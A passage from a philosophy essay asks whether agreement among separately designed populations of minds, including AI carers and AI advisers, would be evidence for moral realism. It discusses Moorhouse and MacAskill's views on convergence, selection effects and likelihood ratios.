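Designers can select populations in this way without intending to deceive anyone. A company may retrain a model whenever the model complains and consider each new version an improvement. Customers may stop paying for gloomy carers, whose makers then go out of business. An outsider would need to know how many versions came before the survivors, and what those versions thought, to judge the survivors' approval. Designers could help by registering each population before knowing whether it would approve, much as medical researchers register trials in advance.

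Selection affects the three beliefs differently. If designers discard populations that dislike caring, contentment among the rest provides no evidence. If they also discard populations that object to the making of more minds, and the objection is still common, their choices cannot explain why. An absence of objections would show only that the selection had worked.

### Why convergence may not happen

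Separately designed populations may never agree about much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, even given advanced AI and reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring one about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They assume that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could have, so approximate agreement would not be enough.

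The agreement we see today does not reassure them, because people with very different values all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria. But if technology let them redesign life completely, the first might create a state of undifferentiated bliss in which nobody wanted anything, which the second might consider almost worthless. Our three care populations would also agree that electricity and repairs matter, whatever else they valued.

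People also conform to avoid the consequences of dissent. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious practice until 1890, when it gave up the practice under pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible moral views. If two walkers each take steps of ten metres in random directions, the typical distance between them after n steps is 10 × √(2n) metres. This is about 14 metres after one step and 1.4 kilometres after 10,000, so we can infer little about where they will finish from a close match at the start.

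The picture shows that present agreement is a poor guide to later agreement, but it does not show that reflection is actually random. If good arguments steadily move people towards the same view, their views may end up more alike than they were at first. Realists and antirealists disagree about whether good arguments do this.

Future people may also have more ways to diverge. Some might stay as they are, while others enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and modify the copies. They might rely on superintelligent AI advisers with different training and personalities. An adviser's training could then influence its users' conclusions much as a designer's aims influence a population. Current chatbots from rival companies have had rather similar effects on people's opinions, so the advisers might instead make people's views more alike. In that case, the advisers' similarities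 could explain the convergence.

In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider realism and antirealism in turn. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same correct beliefs. But the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien, and they might refuse to act on it or avoid learning about it. If antirealism is true, nothing guarantees that people with different starting points will reach the same views through reflection. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

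### The optimists' replies

Moorhouse and MacAskill also present the case for optimism. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. People can therefore hit a narrow target if they are trying to and can tell when they are getting closer. Engineers can see whether an aircraft stays in the air, but it is not obvious what the equivalent test would be for a moral theory.

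Advanced AI might make the search easier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has speculated that humans are so badly suited to philosophy that our greatest philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Future people could have AI systems run billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection.

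Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people who make no mistakes could still reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions. They also doubt that people would follow the advice of their more reflective selves. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and someone buying a partner's birthday present would probably not give the money to strangers instead, even if a more reflective self recommended it. This doubt matters for what the future will be like, but much less for whether agreement is evidence. If many separate populations came to believe the same moral claim and then ignored it, we could still ask what had led them all to believe it.

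Another hope is that very rich people might spend most of their money on doing good, because people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. Some selfish wishes, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, might never be satisfied. People who do spend generously may still disagree about what is good.

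Optimists can also appeal to patience. Altruists care about people who will live later, so they may save more than others and perhaps have more children, and over many generations their values could become dominant. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a patient person can be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. Even if altruism won this way, its success would resemble that of the three surviving care populations. It would have spread because its followers multiplied, which they might have done whether or not their values were correct.

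Moorhouse and MacAskill are not entirely pessimistic, because groups with different values could trade. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way and another the remaining galaxies within reach. Both groups could support such a bargain without either changing its mind about what is good. Their support might look like agreement from outside, but it would be evidence only that the bargain suited them both.

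### Whether surprising agreement is stronger evidence

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that convergence is unlikely, it would naturally seem more impressive if it happened. Their reasoning partly supports this, because they expect shared ethical beliefs to be more likely if realism is true. They suggest that readers who find realism confusing can instead consider whether humans, aliens and AIs with very different starting points would reach the same ethical views under the right conditions.

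Suppose someone thinks that populations with different designers would converge with probability 0.4 if there are moral truths that they can discover, and 0.05 otherwise. Convergence would then favour such truths by a likelihood ratio of 8. Someone more optimistic about convergence, who expects good advice and common preferences to bring everyone together even without such truths, might put the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. For them, convergence would be weaker evidence, with a ratio of only 1.5.

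To count against debunking, convergence has to be more surprising if there are no moral truths for the populations to discover than if there are. Someone who gave convergence a probability of 0.05 on both views would be just as surprised by it as the pessimist, but would learn nothing about which view is right.

Surprising agreement should also make us look harder for a common cause, as the calculation about the shared flaw showed. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention several possible future causes. Some ideas might be so persuasive that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them, and they might discourage further changes of mind. Competition might determine which values survive without anyone having chosen them. If 0.05 already includes the chance of such causes, the ratio remains 8. If the pessimist considered only random walks, 0.05 is too low, and raising it to 0.2 would reduce the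 ratio to 2.

Convergence would be harder to explain away if the populations had recorded their views before any contact, if their designers had wanted different things, and if nobody had discarded the populations that disagreed. The content of the view would matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a true morality to demand things that most people would rather not do. If separate populations all came to accept such an unwelcome view, wishful thinking and the designers' commercial interests could not easily explain it, though a flaw in the methods used to create the populations still could.
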